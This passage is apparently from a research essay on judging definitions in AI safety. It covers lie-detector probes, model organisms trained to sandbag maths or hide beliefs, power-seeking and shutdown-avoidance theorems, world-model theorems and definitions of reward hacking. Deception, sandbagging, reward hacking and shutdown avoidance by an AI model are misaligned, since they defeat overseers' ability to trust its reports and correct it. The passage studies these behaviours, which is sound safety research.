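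In the simplest case, a single internal variable corresponds to the intention. Refusal seems to work like this in some models, where one direction in the activations reliably makes the model refuse a request. An intention might also be made up of several simpler states, or the model might represent the same fact in a few overlapping ways. In the hardest case, the intention is a real pattern in the model's behaviour but doesn't correspond to any particular part of the mechanism. For example, we can describe a chess program that searches through possible moves as knowing that one move is better than another, although this knowledge isn't stored anywhere apart from the search itself.

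Angelou and Smith suggest breaking strategic deception into the abilities an AI system probably needs for it, such as modelling the world, itself and its users, pursuing long-term goals, and hiding its reasoning. Researchers could then look for each ability separately. These abilities are common enough to study today, and it would be dangerous to wait for examples of real scheming to train a detector on.

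The FAR.AI team is more optimistic. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when someone asks if it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it won't be caught, or that keeps its story consistent across many situations, probably has to represent both the truth it is hiding and the fact that it is being deceptive. If the team is right, labels for strategic deception should produce better probes than labels for a broader category that includes reflexive answers. If strategic deception is more like the chess program's knowledge, a probe could fail even though the definition is good, and a monitor that reads the model's words and actions might still detect the deception.

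### Four studies and their labels

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that linear probes could detect strategic deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that they trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where a model might deceive on its own initiative. The training text consisted of factual statements under one instruction or the other. So although the study was about strategic deception, its training labels recorded only which instruction the model had received.

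In the headline result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to replicate this in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold for flagging a reply from the scores of individual tokens (words or pieces of words), although the probe averages its scores over a whole reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a test set about roleplaying, down from 96%.

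Kretschmar and colleagues then built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on several types of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). The labels come from a definition of lying as stating something the model believes to be false. Both Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe and an older detector, which uses a model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions, performed close to chance in many settings. In a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could detect the lies. That probe's success means the labels correspond to something in the activations, though what it detected might be a quirk of the benchmark.

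Some of the labels are doubtful. One part of Liars' Bench puts a model under pressure to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science, and labels it as lying if it does so after answering correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one set of these responses. It disagreed with the key for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the key is wrong, a model can get the label "lying" for giving the right answer. (The checking model may have made mistakes too.)

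Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, use a narrower definition of lying. They require the model to know, in the context where it makes a statement, that the statement is false, while Liars' Bench accepts evidence that the model holds the contrary belief in any context. A model that has learned to give wrong answers by rote whenever it sees a trigger phrase might therefore count as lying under the Liars' Bench definition but not under theirs. When Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms, they found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said.

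Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours. One type gets English-language maths questions wrong on purpose, another makes up citations about AI safety, and another believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Each states its secret in its chain of thought and conceals it in its answers. To check that the models hadn't just learned the beliefs by rote, they tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating into French a first-person sentence in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the models with a secret about gender behaved as intended 60% of the time in one version and 78% in the other. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

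Cooney and colleagues also collected prompted lies. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and added one of 64 prompts that encouraged it to lie. The table below compares the detectors' median performance on prompted and trained-in lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labelled honest. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

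| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' chains of thought did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases where the chain of thought revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

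In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of detector. They trained Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, using about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training. On types left out, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 or 0.99.

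Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a statement that is false and that the model knows to be false. To apply this, they looked for answers that contradicted what the model had said under neutral questioning, then had GPT-5 review the labels, about a quarter of which changed. They instructed GPT-5 to use a broader definition, which includes omissions, evasions and technically true but misleading statements, and not to infer intent. The laptop chatbot lied according to these instructions but not according to the definition in the main text.

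They chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed best with a human annotator on five or ten examples from each of seven categories. It agreed with her on every example of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), but on only 60% of the examples from games. So one person's judgements helped determine which labels these detectors learned from, even though the detector test is meant to be an alternative to the fidelity test.

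### Transfer as evidence for a definition

Suppose researchers use a definition to label cases in one setting and train a detector on those labels. If the detector then picks out cases in another setting that someone has established as deceptive without using the definition, its success there isn't circular, because the definition didn't supply the labels it was tested against. The best explanation may be that the definition picks out something real that the old and new cases share. This argument gets stronger as the settings become less alike.

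But the two settings can also share something irrelevant. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly distinguished lies about science and history from honest answers. All of the lies came from prompts that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

It's also hard to confirm the new cases by other means. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method has already exposed, and the most worrying lies may be ones no existing method exposes.

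Smith and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes pays off. If neither has a lie detector, or both do, each should win about half the time. If only one has a detector and wins more often, the detector probably provides useful information, but that information might not be about lying. In the party game Werewolf, for example, werewolves have more reason to lie than other players, so a detector that only recognised werewolves would also help. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the advantage carries over to variations and related games. They also warn that current models may struggle to lie without a private scratchpad, and that a player who could read its opponent's scratchpad would have little need for a detector.

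The "did you lie?" probe comes closest so far to meeting this standard. Cooney and colleagues trained it on lies about which country a city is in, then tested it on a model instructed to treat the user as a man or a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these denials, while Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe did no better than chance. The "did you lie?" probe did much worse when Cooney and colleagues trained the same secret into the model instead of giving it instructions. They attribute the drop to the training. Another possible explanation is that the probe had partly learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to lie, since both the geography lies and the prompted denials were instructed.

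None of the four studies compares rival definitions by changing the labels and keeping everything else the same. Cooney and colleagues came close in a small experiment, training three versions of their probe that differed only in whether the follow-up question was about the model lying, being honest or being truthful. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the lying version and 0.79 for the other two, and the best wording varied across models. This suggests that the choice between these near-synonyms hardly matters for detection, but it is little evidence about choices that would change which transcripts count as lies.

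How much transfer to demand of a detector depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They think the weak hope is plausible and the strong one well out of reach. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could fulfil the weak hope, but it would not be evidence for a particular definition of lying.

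### Who is to blame when transfer fails?

A detector's failure in a new setting doesn't necessarily count against the definition, because the detector itself may be at fault. In the table, Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained-in lies, close to chance, but it still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. Some information about lying had carried over, but much of it was lost because Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary text. The probe may also be too simple. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once, and concludes that a universal detector may need more expressive probes and more varied training data.

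A detector sometimes fails because of its training data rather than the definition of deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 70 billion, measured on a mix of lies that a prompt had asked for and lies that the models told spontaneously. The detector was almost perfect on the prompted lies, but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous ones from the smaller model and 2% from the larger. *Scaling Trends* doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. If their subtlety explains the misses, a detector trained on more subtle lies should do better, and the definition doesn't need to change.

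Failed transfer may also be due to how the model was trained. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but failed to detect sycophantic lies. The split between sycophantic lying and the other kinds was much smaller in base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into chatbots. The definition was the same for base models and chatbots, so it alone can't explain the difference.

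The same researchers found that a probe trained on all the kinds of lie at once did well on all of them. They concluded that some directions in the activations track truth in general, and that poor transfer doesn't rule this out. But such a probe could also work by adding up several unrelated signals, one for each kind of lie. Researchers would need to test the probe on a kind of lie absent from its training to exclude that possibility.

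The strongest evidence against the definitions comes from Hopkins and colleagues, who found that surface resemblance between settings predicted detector transfer better than their categories of lie did. Training on cases where a model denied being able to produce pictures made of text helped detect cases where it played chess badly on purpose. In both, the model claimed to be less able than it was. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. They suggest that their categories, which come from human intuitions, may not match anything that models represent.

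They also suggest that some of the labels may be wrong. A model may change its answer to please a user because it was unsure, without intending to mislead. Nearly half the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed a related type of case, in which models favoured their own earlier answers. In other cases, the model may not know why it did what it did. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that a star marks the correct answer, and then starred a wrong one. Models that chose it often gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie, but if the model had no access to the real cause of its choice, it concealed nothing. It then didn't lie by their own definition, so no training could teach it to report a lie.

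To show that the definition is at fault, researchers would have to find a rival definition that does better under the same conditions. They could start by labeling Hopkins and colleagues' transcripts twice, once by the definition in the main text and once by the broader instructions to GPT-5, and training a detector on each set of labels. Players in Smith and colleagues' games could then use one detector or the other. If misleading truths are a common tactic in those games, players using the detector trained on the broader definition should have an advantage. If they don't, there is less reason to accept that definition's vagueness.

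## What does a theorem show about the definition it uses?

When a detector fails, researchers can blame the labels, the training data or the model instead of the definition. When a valid proof reaches a wrong conclusion, they have fewer things to blame, because the conclusion depends only on the proof's definitions and assumptions. Mathematicians have long judged definitions by what they can prove with them, but they have also learned that a valid proof can be a poor reason to accept a definition.

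### Definitions that come out of proofs

The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). The book is a dialogue in which a class argues about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. For a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces, V − E + F seems always to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The class discusses the following proof. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face is gone, it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then take away the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each time, this removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one face and one corner, so the total again stays the same. For the last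 triangle, V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

But there are counterexamples. A square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. For a cube with a smaller cube in the middle of its top face, V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. One could respond that these solids aren't really polyhedra, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. Taken to its limit, this would mean defining a polyhedron as any solid for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem certain but worthless.

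A better response is to find the step where the proof breaks down. The picture frame won't stretch flat after a face is removed. The stacked cubes have a ring-shaped face, and a line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two, so the line adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem therefore holds for solids that do stretch flat and have no ring-shaped faces. Nobody would have arrived at this definition by asking what people mean by "polyhedron". The definition also did more than save the theorem, because mathematicians later found that V − E + F, now called the Euler characteristic, describes a property of a surface that stays the same however someone bends it.

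The philosopher Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, compares two definitions of a prime number. At school, a prime is a number other than 1 that is evenly divisible only by 1 and itself. By the second definition, a number other than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product of two numbers, it divides at least one of them. The definitions pick out the same primes among the ordinary counting numbers, but not among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The number 2 still can't be broken into smaller factors, so it is prime by the school definition. But it divides 6 without dividing 1 + √−5 or 1 − √−5, so it isn't prime by the second. Number theorists now use the second definition because the most important facts about primes turned out to depend on it.

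This is the same method as replacing a definition with a rival and checking whether the result still holds. Within the counting numbers, no theorem can give researchers a reason to prefer either definition, so they have to use a wider setting to see which one the theorems depend on.

Tappenden also asks what makes a definition fruitful and not just convenient. The Legendre symbol takes a whole number n and an odd prime p. It is 0 if p divides n, 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by p, and −1 otherwise. Number theorists can use it to state a famous law about pairs of primes in one line instead of several cases. That looks like cheating, since the cases have moved into the definition. Anyone could produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn in the same way, by defining a property shared only by milkshakes and Saturn.

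Tappenden argues that later mathematics justified the symbol. It behaves well under multiplication, and it turned out to be a special case of the Artin symbol, the central function in a much more general law that took almost two centuries to find. The general theory also helps explain why the original law is true, which earlier proofs had not made clear. A fruitful definition like this one explains things that nobody had in mind when introducing it, while a merely convenient one shortens the statement it was made for. The 2024 article *History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* similarly treats fruitfulness as a prediction, usually unspoken, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. If so, a definition's first theorem is only modest evidence in its favour.

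### Power as average attainable value

The theorems on power-seeking are the best-known attempt to prove something about the convergent subgoals that interested Shimi. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the environment as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function R gives each state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count, and V*(s) is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s. The power of a state is then

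POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over being in s already. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues work this out for three states, which we can picture as situations a robot could be in. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

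| The robot's situation | POWER | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off for good | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| In a room with a cupboard that it can visit but must leave at once | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Free to settle in either of two rooms | 2/3 | 0.67 |

A robot that is off gets the reward of its one state, which averages 1/2. A robot with two rooms can stay in the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. The robot with the cupboard has a choice only on every other step. These values fit the intuition that more options mean more power.

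The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of reassigning a given reward function's rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Staying alive is best in four of them, and death is best in the other two.

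Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two sets don't overlap with each other or the remaining outcomes. Then at least as many of the reassigned reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single outcome that the agent can't leave, while staying on leads to many outcomes. So the optimal policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions, in this sense of "most".

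It is less clear what this shows about the definition of power, because the theorem about shutdown doesn't use POWER. It compares sets of outcomes, and it would still hold if Turner and colleagues had defined power differently or not at all. A companion result does need the definition. It shows that, under similar conditions, the state with more options also has more POWER for most distributions of rewards. Together, the two results justify calling shutdown avoidance power-seeking.

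But the companion result isn't true by definition. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time and the second two thirds. The two measures can differ because POWER averages how much an agent could gain, while the theorems count how many reward functions make an action optimal. An action can be much better than the alternative under a few reward functions and slightly worse under the rest.

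POWER also depends heavily on the modeller's choices. If the distribution rewards only being switched off, the robot has the most POWER when it is off. Counting reassigned reward functions weights them all equally, though designers try to pick good ones. The description of the states matters too. Suppose each state includes a record of every action so far. In the model, a robot that is off still "chooses" actions, which do nothing except lengthen the record. If every possible record has its own random reward, the robot has as much POWER off as on. To exclude this, the modeller has to decide, without a theorem to settle the matter, that a goal couldn't be about such records.

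### From optimal policies to trained ones

The most influential objection to the power-seeking theorems is that training doesn't produce optimal policies, and Turner has made it himself. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a LessWrong post that presents the early results. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

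Besides making mistakes, a network trained by reinforcement learning needn't have reward as its goal, even though reward changed its behaviour during training. If the laptop shop rewards its chatbot for every sale, training strengthens whatever habits came before sales, such as mentioning discounts. The finished chatbot might go on mentioning discounts when this no longer sells anything. A theorem about policies that maximise reward doesn't apply to such a chatbot, however long it was trained.

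Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to generalise because researchers try to bring policies closer to optimality. Optimal agents can also be a sensible starting point, as frictionless surfaces are in physics, if the conclusion still holds without the simplification. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the underlying thesis as roughly that a wide variety of agents will find power helpful to their goals and will therefore pursue it. The theorems about optimal policies support the claim that power is helpful, but whether agents will pursue it depends on how they choose what to do.

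Turner and Tadepalli therefore dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, which could be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or a number. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways if, whenever some settings make it favour A, there are n ways of rearranging those settings that make it favour B, and different rearrangements never produce the same settings. They prove that at least n times as many of the rearranged settings favour B as favour A. The proof matches each arrangement that favours A with n arrangements that favour B, and no two arrangements that favour A share a match.

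In the Pac-Man example, death can be swapped with either fruit, so n is 2, which matches the four-to-two split of the orders. Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose player has five possible first moves. A procedure that picks the first move with the highest immediate reward is retargetable in four ways from moving down to the other moves.

The theorem is more general than it first appears. One of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Another picks an outcome at random. Both are retargetable from death to survival, so both "tend to seek power", although neither wants anything. Someone who judged the definition by intuition would object to it for that reason. Among their simple examples, the theorem excludes only a procedure that ignores its settings and always chooses death.

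The generality has a different drawback for safety researchers. The result no longer depends on optimality, or on anything resembling a goal, so whether it applies to real systems depends on whether their training is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, because companies want to use the same method for many jobs. Researchers could test whether a method is retargetable by training copies of a system on rewards that differ only in which outcomes they favour, and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. They would also need to know whether those rewards resemble ones that anyone would use.

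Turner and Tadepalli keep the earlier idea that a policy seeks power when it heads for states with a high average optimal value. But their theorem only counts how many settings favour each set of outcomes. They connect the theorem to power by noting that powerful states generally lead to more outcomes. So the more realistic result, like the one about shutdown, would still hold if power were defined differently.

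### Competent agents and world models

Another theorem concerns the *world model*, an agent's knowledge of how its environment will respond to its actions. The term is vague. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for models that predict what happens next, for video generators and for learned simulators, and one can also view a policy as implicitly containing a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) chose a definition that let them prove this last idea.

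They start by defining a competent agent. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. An agent is competent up to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

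P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't require the robot to plan, have beliefs or be rational.

A world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, each close to the true value. A transition probability P is the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any competent agent determines such estimates, with an error of at most

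√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose pressing a reset button restarts the machine 70% of the time, and δ is 0.1. The estimate could be off by 0.22 for an agent competent up to depth 11, but by only 0.07 for one competent up to depth 101.

The proof gives a procedure for finding the estimates. The robot must press the button ten times, returning to the machine after each attempt, and can pursue either of two goals: that the machine restarts at most r times, or that it restarts more than r times. The robot's actions show which goal it has chosen. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so an optimal robot chooses that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. A switch at 7 means that the button works between about 64% and 74% of the time. More presses narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for other states and actions fills in the rest of the model.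 An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues also show that the result does not extend to an agent that only pursues goals it must reach on its next move. No procedure can recover anything useful about the probabilities from such an agent. A robot like this needs to know that the reset button is the best thing to press, but not whether the button works 70% or 90% of the time.

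We can find out which parts of the definition of competence the proof needs by deleting them one at a time. It needs multi-step goals, since nothing can be recovered without them, but it uses only n fairly simple goals, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at *every* goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and keep the broader definition because it is easier to state. The theorem is therefore not a reason to require an agent to be good at everything.

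The goals that the proof does need are rather odd. For example, few people would ask a maintenance robot to make a machine restart at most seven times out of ten, and a robot could be excellent at ordinary repairs but very bad at this. Richens and colleagues partly addressed the problem with an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is useful evidence that the procedure can still work when the theorem's assumptions fail, but the environment was tiny.

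The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a version without that assumption, which would bring the result closer to real systems. The estimates can also be poor for rare events, which matters for safety. If the reset button starts a fire one time in a thousand, an agent competent to depth 101 may have a policy that is compatible with the button never starting a fire.

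Whether the theorem supports the definition of a world model depends on why someone wants the definition. The theorem provides exactly what an engineer needs to predict an environment by querying a capable agent. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent consults an internal simulator before acting, because, as Richens and colleagues say, it establishes that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The encoded model also differs from the map of the grid that Arghal and colleagues recovered from a language model's activations. That map recorded where things were but not what would happen next.

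### How a valid theorem can fail its definition

A definition can be so broad that almost anything satisfies it. Suppose a researcher defines a deceptive chatbot as one whose replies could give some customer a false belief. The researcher can easily prove that every chatbot that answers questions is deceptive, because a customer can misunderstand anything. The theorem is true, but a shop can't use it to decide which chatbot to replace.

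Richens and colleagues make this complaint about the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. They explain that, under strong assumptions, the proof shows only that the controller's policy must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state, and the theorem counts such a policy as a model. But a thermostat stuck on "heat" also has a deterministic policy, and it contains no information about the room. Their own definition avoids this problem, because the agents that look only one move ahead can do well without a world model in their sense.

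A theorem can also rest on assumptions that exclude every real system. For example, a proof might show that a small penalty for misleading customers will make a chatbot honest, provided that the chatbot knows exactly what each customer will conclude from every possible sentence. No chatbot knows this, so the proof gives us no reason to think the definition of "misleading" is good, although it might be. Sometimes a result still holds approximately when an assumption is false, as it did in the experiment with 20 states, but somebody has to show this separately.

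The remaining failure is a definition that already contains the theorem's conclusion. Suppose someone defines a scheming chatbot as one that hides its aims and resists being switched off, and then proves that scheming chatbots resist being switched off. The theorem can't help predict that resistance, because anyone checking whether a chatbot is scheming would already have to find out whether it resists being switched off.

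This failure is hard to recognise because the conclusion of any valid proof is in some sense contained in its premises. An easy proof isn't a reliable sign of the failure. Tappenden quotes a textbook where Michael Spivak says that Stokes' theorem, a central result in calculus, is trivial because its terms have been properly defined, and that it has significant consequences. A more useful test is whether anyone can tell that the definition applies without first checking the conclusion. The theorem about competent agents passes this test, because we can measure how often a robot achieves its goals without knowing whether it has a world model.

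Richens and colleagues suspect that some experiments on neural networks assume what they are meant to show. To show that a network has a world model, interpretability researchers alter what seems to be its internal representation of the world and check that its behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring consistent behaviour under such changes comes close to assuming a causal world model.

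### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with a *proof assistant*, such as Lean. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from what came before. A proof that Lean accepts is very unlikely to contain a gap. But Lean can't check that a definition means what its name suggests, because names don't affect whether a proof is valid. For example, someone could formalise the good regulator theorem, define "contains a world model" as having a deterministic policy, and still get a valid proof.

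Mistakes of this kind can be small and hard to spot. Suppose the laptop shop wants to prove that its ordering system never sells more laptops than it has. A programmer uses whole numbers starting from 0 and writes the claim as "stock − sales ≥ 0". Lean will accept a proof of this for any ordering system, even one that sells 500 laptops from a stock of 3, because subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 500 is 0. The claim is provable but unfaithful, because it doesn't express what the shop wanted to prove. The faithful version, "sales ≤ stock", would be false for that system.

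Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a theorem about safe agents assumes that an agent both always obeys its overseer and sometimes doesn't, no agent fits the description, and any conclusion follows. A contradiction may be much less obvious in a long list of technical conditions.

A formal statement is more likely to mistranslate the informal one when a language model writes both the statement and its proof. If training rewards the model whenever Lean accepts its work, the model can be rewarded for a wrong translation, because an unfaithful statement is often easier to prove than a faithful one.

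Lean can help expose such errors if someone thinks of the right things to prove. One useful thing to prove is that at least one system satisfies all the assumptions, which rules out a contradiction among them. Another is that the definition applies to a clear case and not to a clear non-case. For the ordering system, the programmer could try to prove that selling 500 laptops from a stock of 3 violates the condition, and would discover that it doesn't. Choosing the clear cases still requires judging what the word was supposed to mean, and the fidelity test relies on the same kind of judgement.

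## Can one definition of reward hacking support both a theorem and a better training method?

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*. The laptop shop might reward its chatbot for sales, although it wants customers to get laptops that suit them. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true one. One attempt to define this exactly came with both a theorem and a training method, so two of the tests apply to it. It was a response to an earlier definition that almost no proxy could satisfy.

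### A definition that almost no proxy satisfies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the proxy, and J₂(π) the total under the true reward. Given an environment and a set of policies, the two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ with

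J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are *unhackable*, meaning that no policy change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

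This assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 a day under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 a day under the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is now hackable too.

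The theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions (at least two), where rewards depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either at least one of them gives every policy in the set the same value, or both rank the policies in the same order.

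The reasoning is easiest to follow for a chatbot that can choose at random, at the start, between the best possible policy and the worst. It can set its chance of choosing the best one anywhere from 0 to 100%, so a "30% mixture" chooses the best policy 30% of the time. If some other policy earns as much proxy reward as the 30% mixture and as much true reward as the 50% mixture, then the 40% mixture earns more proxy reward than that policy but less true reward, so the rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof to reach the same conclusion for policies that can't make a choice at the start and stick to it.

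Restricting attention to policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because each of these sets contains an open set. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues stated that an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this needs another condition. With just two policies, a proxy that ranks them as the true reward does is equivalent to it, one that reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is constant. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' *visit counts*, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one line.

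Under this definition, nearly every proxy that people use is hackable, so calling a proxy hackable hardly distinguishes it from any other. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" because it is symmetric: it also counts a pair of rewards as hackable if some policy with a low proxy reward has a very high true reward, even if training would never find that policy. For example, they say a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

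The theorem is still useful, because it rules out an attractive plan. One might have hoped to find a simplified reward that is safe to optimise without limit, and the theorem shows that this is impossible for large sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the policies or the amount of optimisation, or do without reward optimisation. (Whether the theorem covers a real neural network is less clear. A network with limited parameters may not be able to make every small adjustment, and Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without open subsets that go either way.)

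The definition has also been useful beyond its original problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* replaces the two rewards with two models of how the environment works, and calls the models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The original proof doesn't apply to this case, but a more general one covers both cases and shows that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

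### Two requirements and a new definition

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins with two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. One is that the definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the designer's aims. Training a system on the negative of the true reward will lower the true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't reward hacking, because the negated reward was never a good proxy. Skalse and colleagues' definition counts the negated reward as hackable.

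A definition should also specify how low the true reward must fall. Training has clearly gone wrong when it makes a language model produce nonsense, but it is less obvious that we should call it hacking when the answers are merely mediocre.

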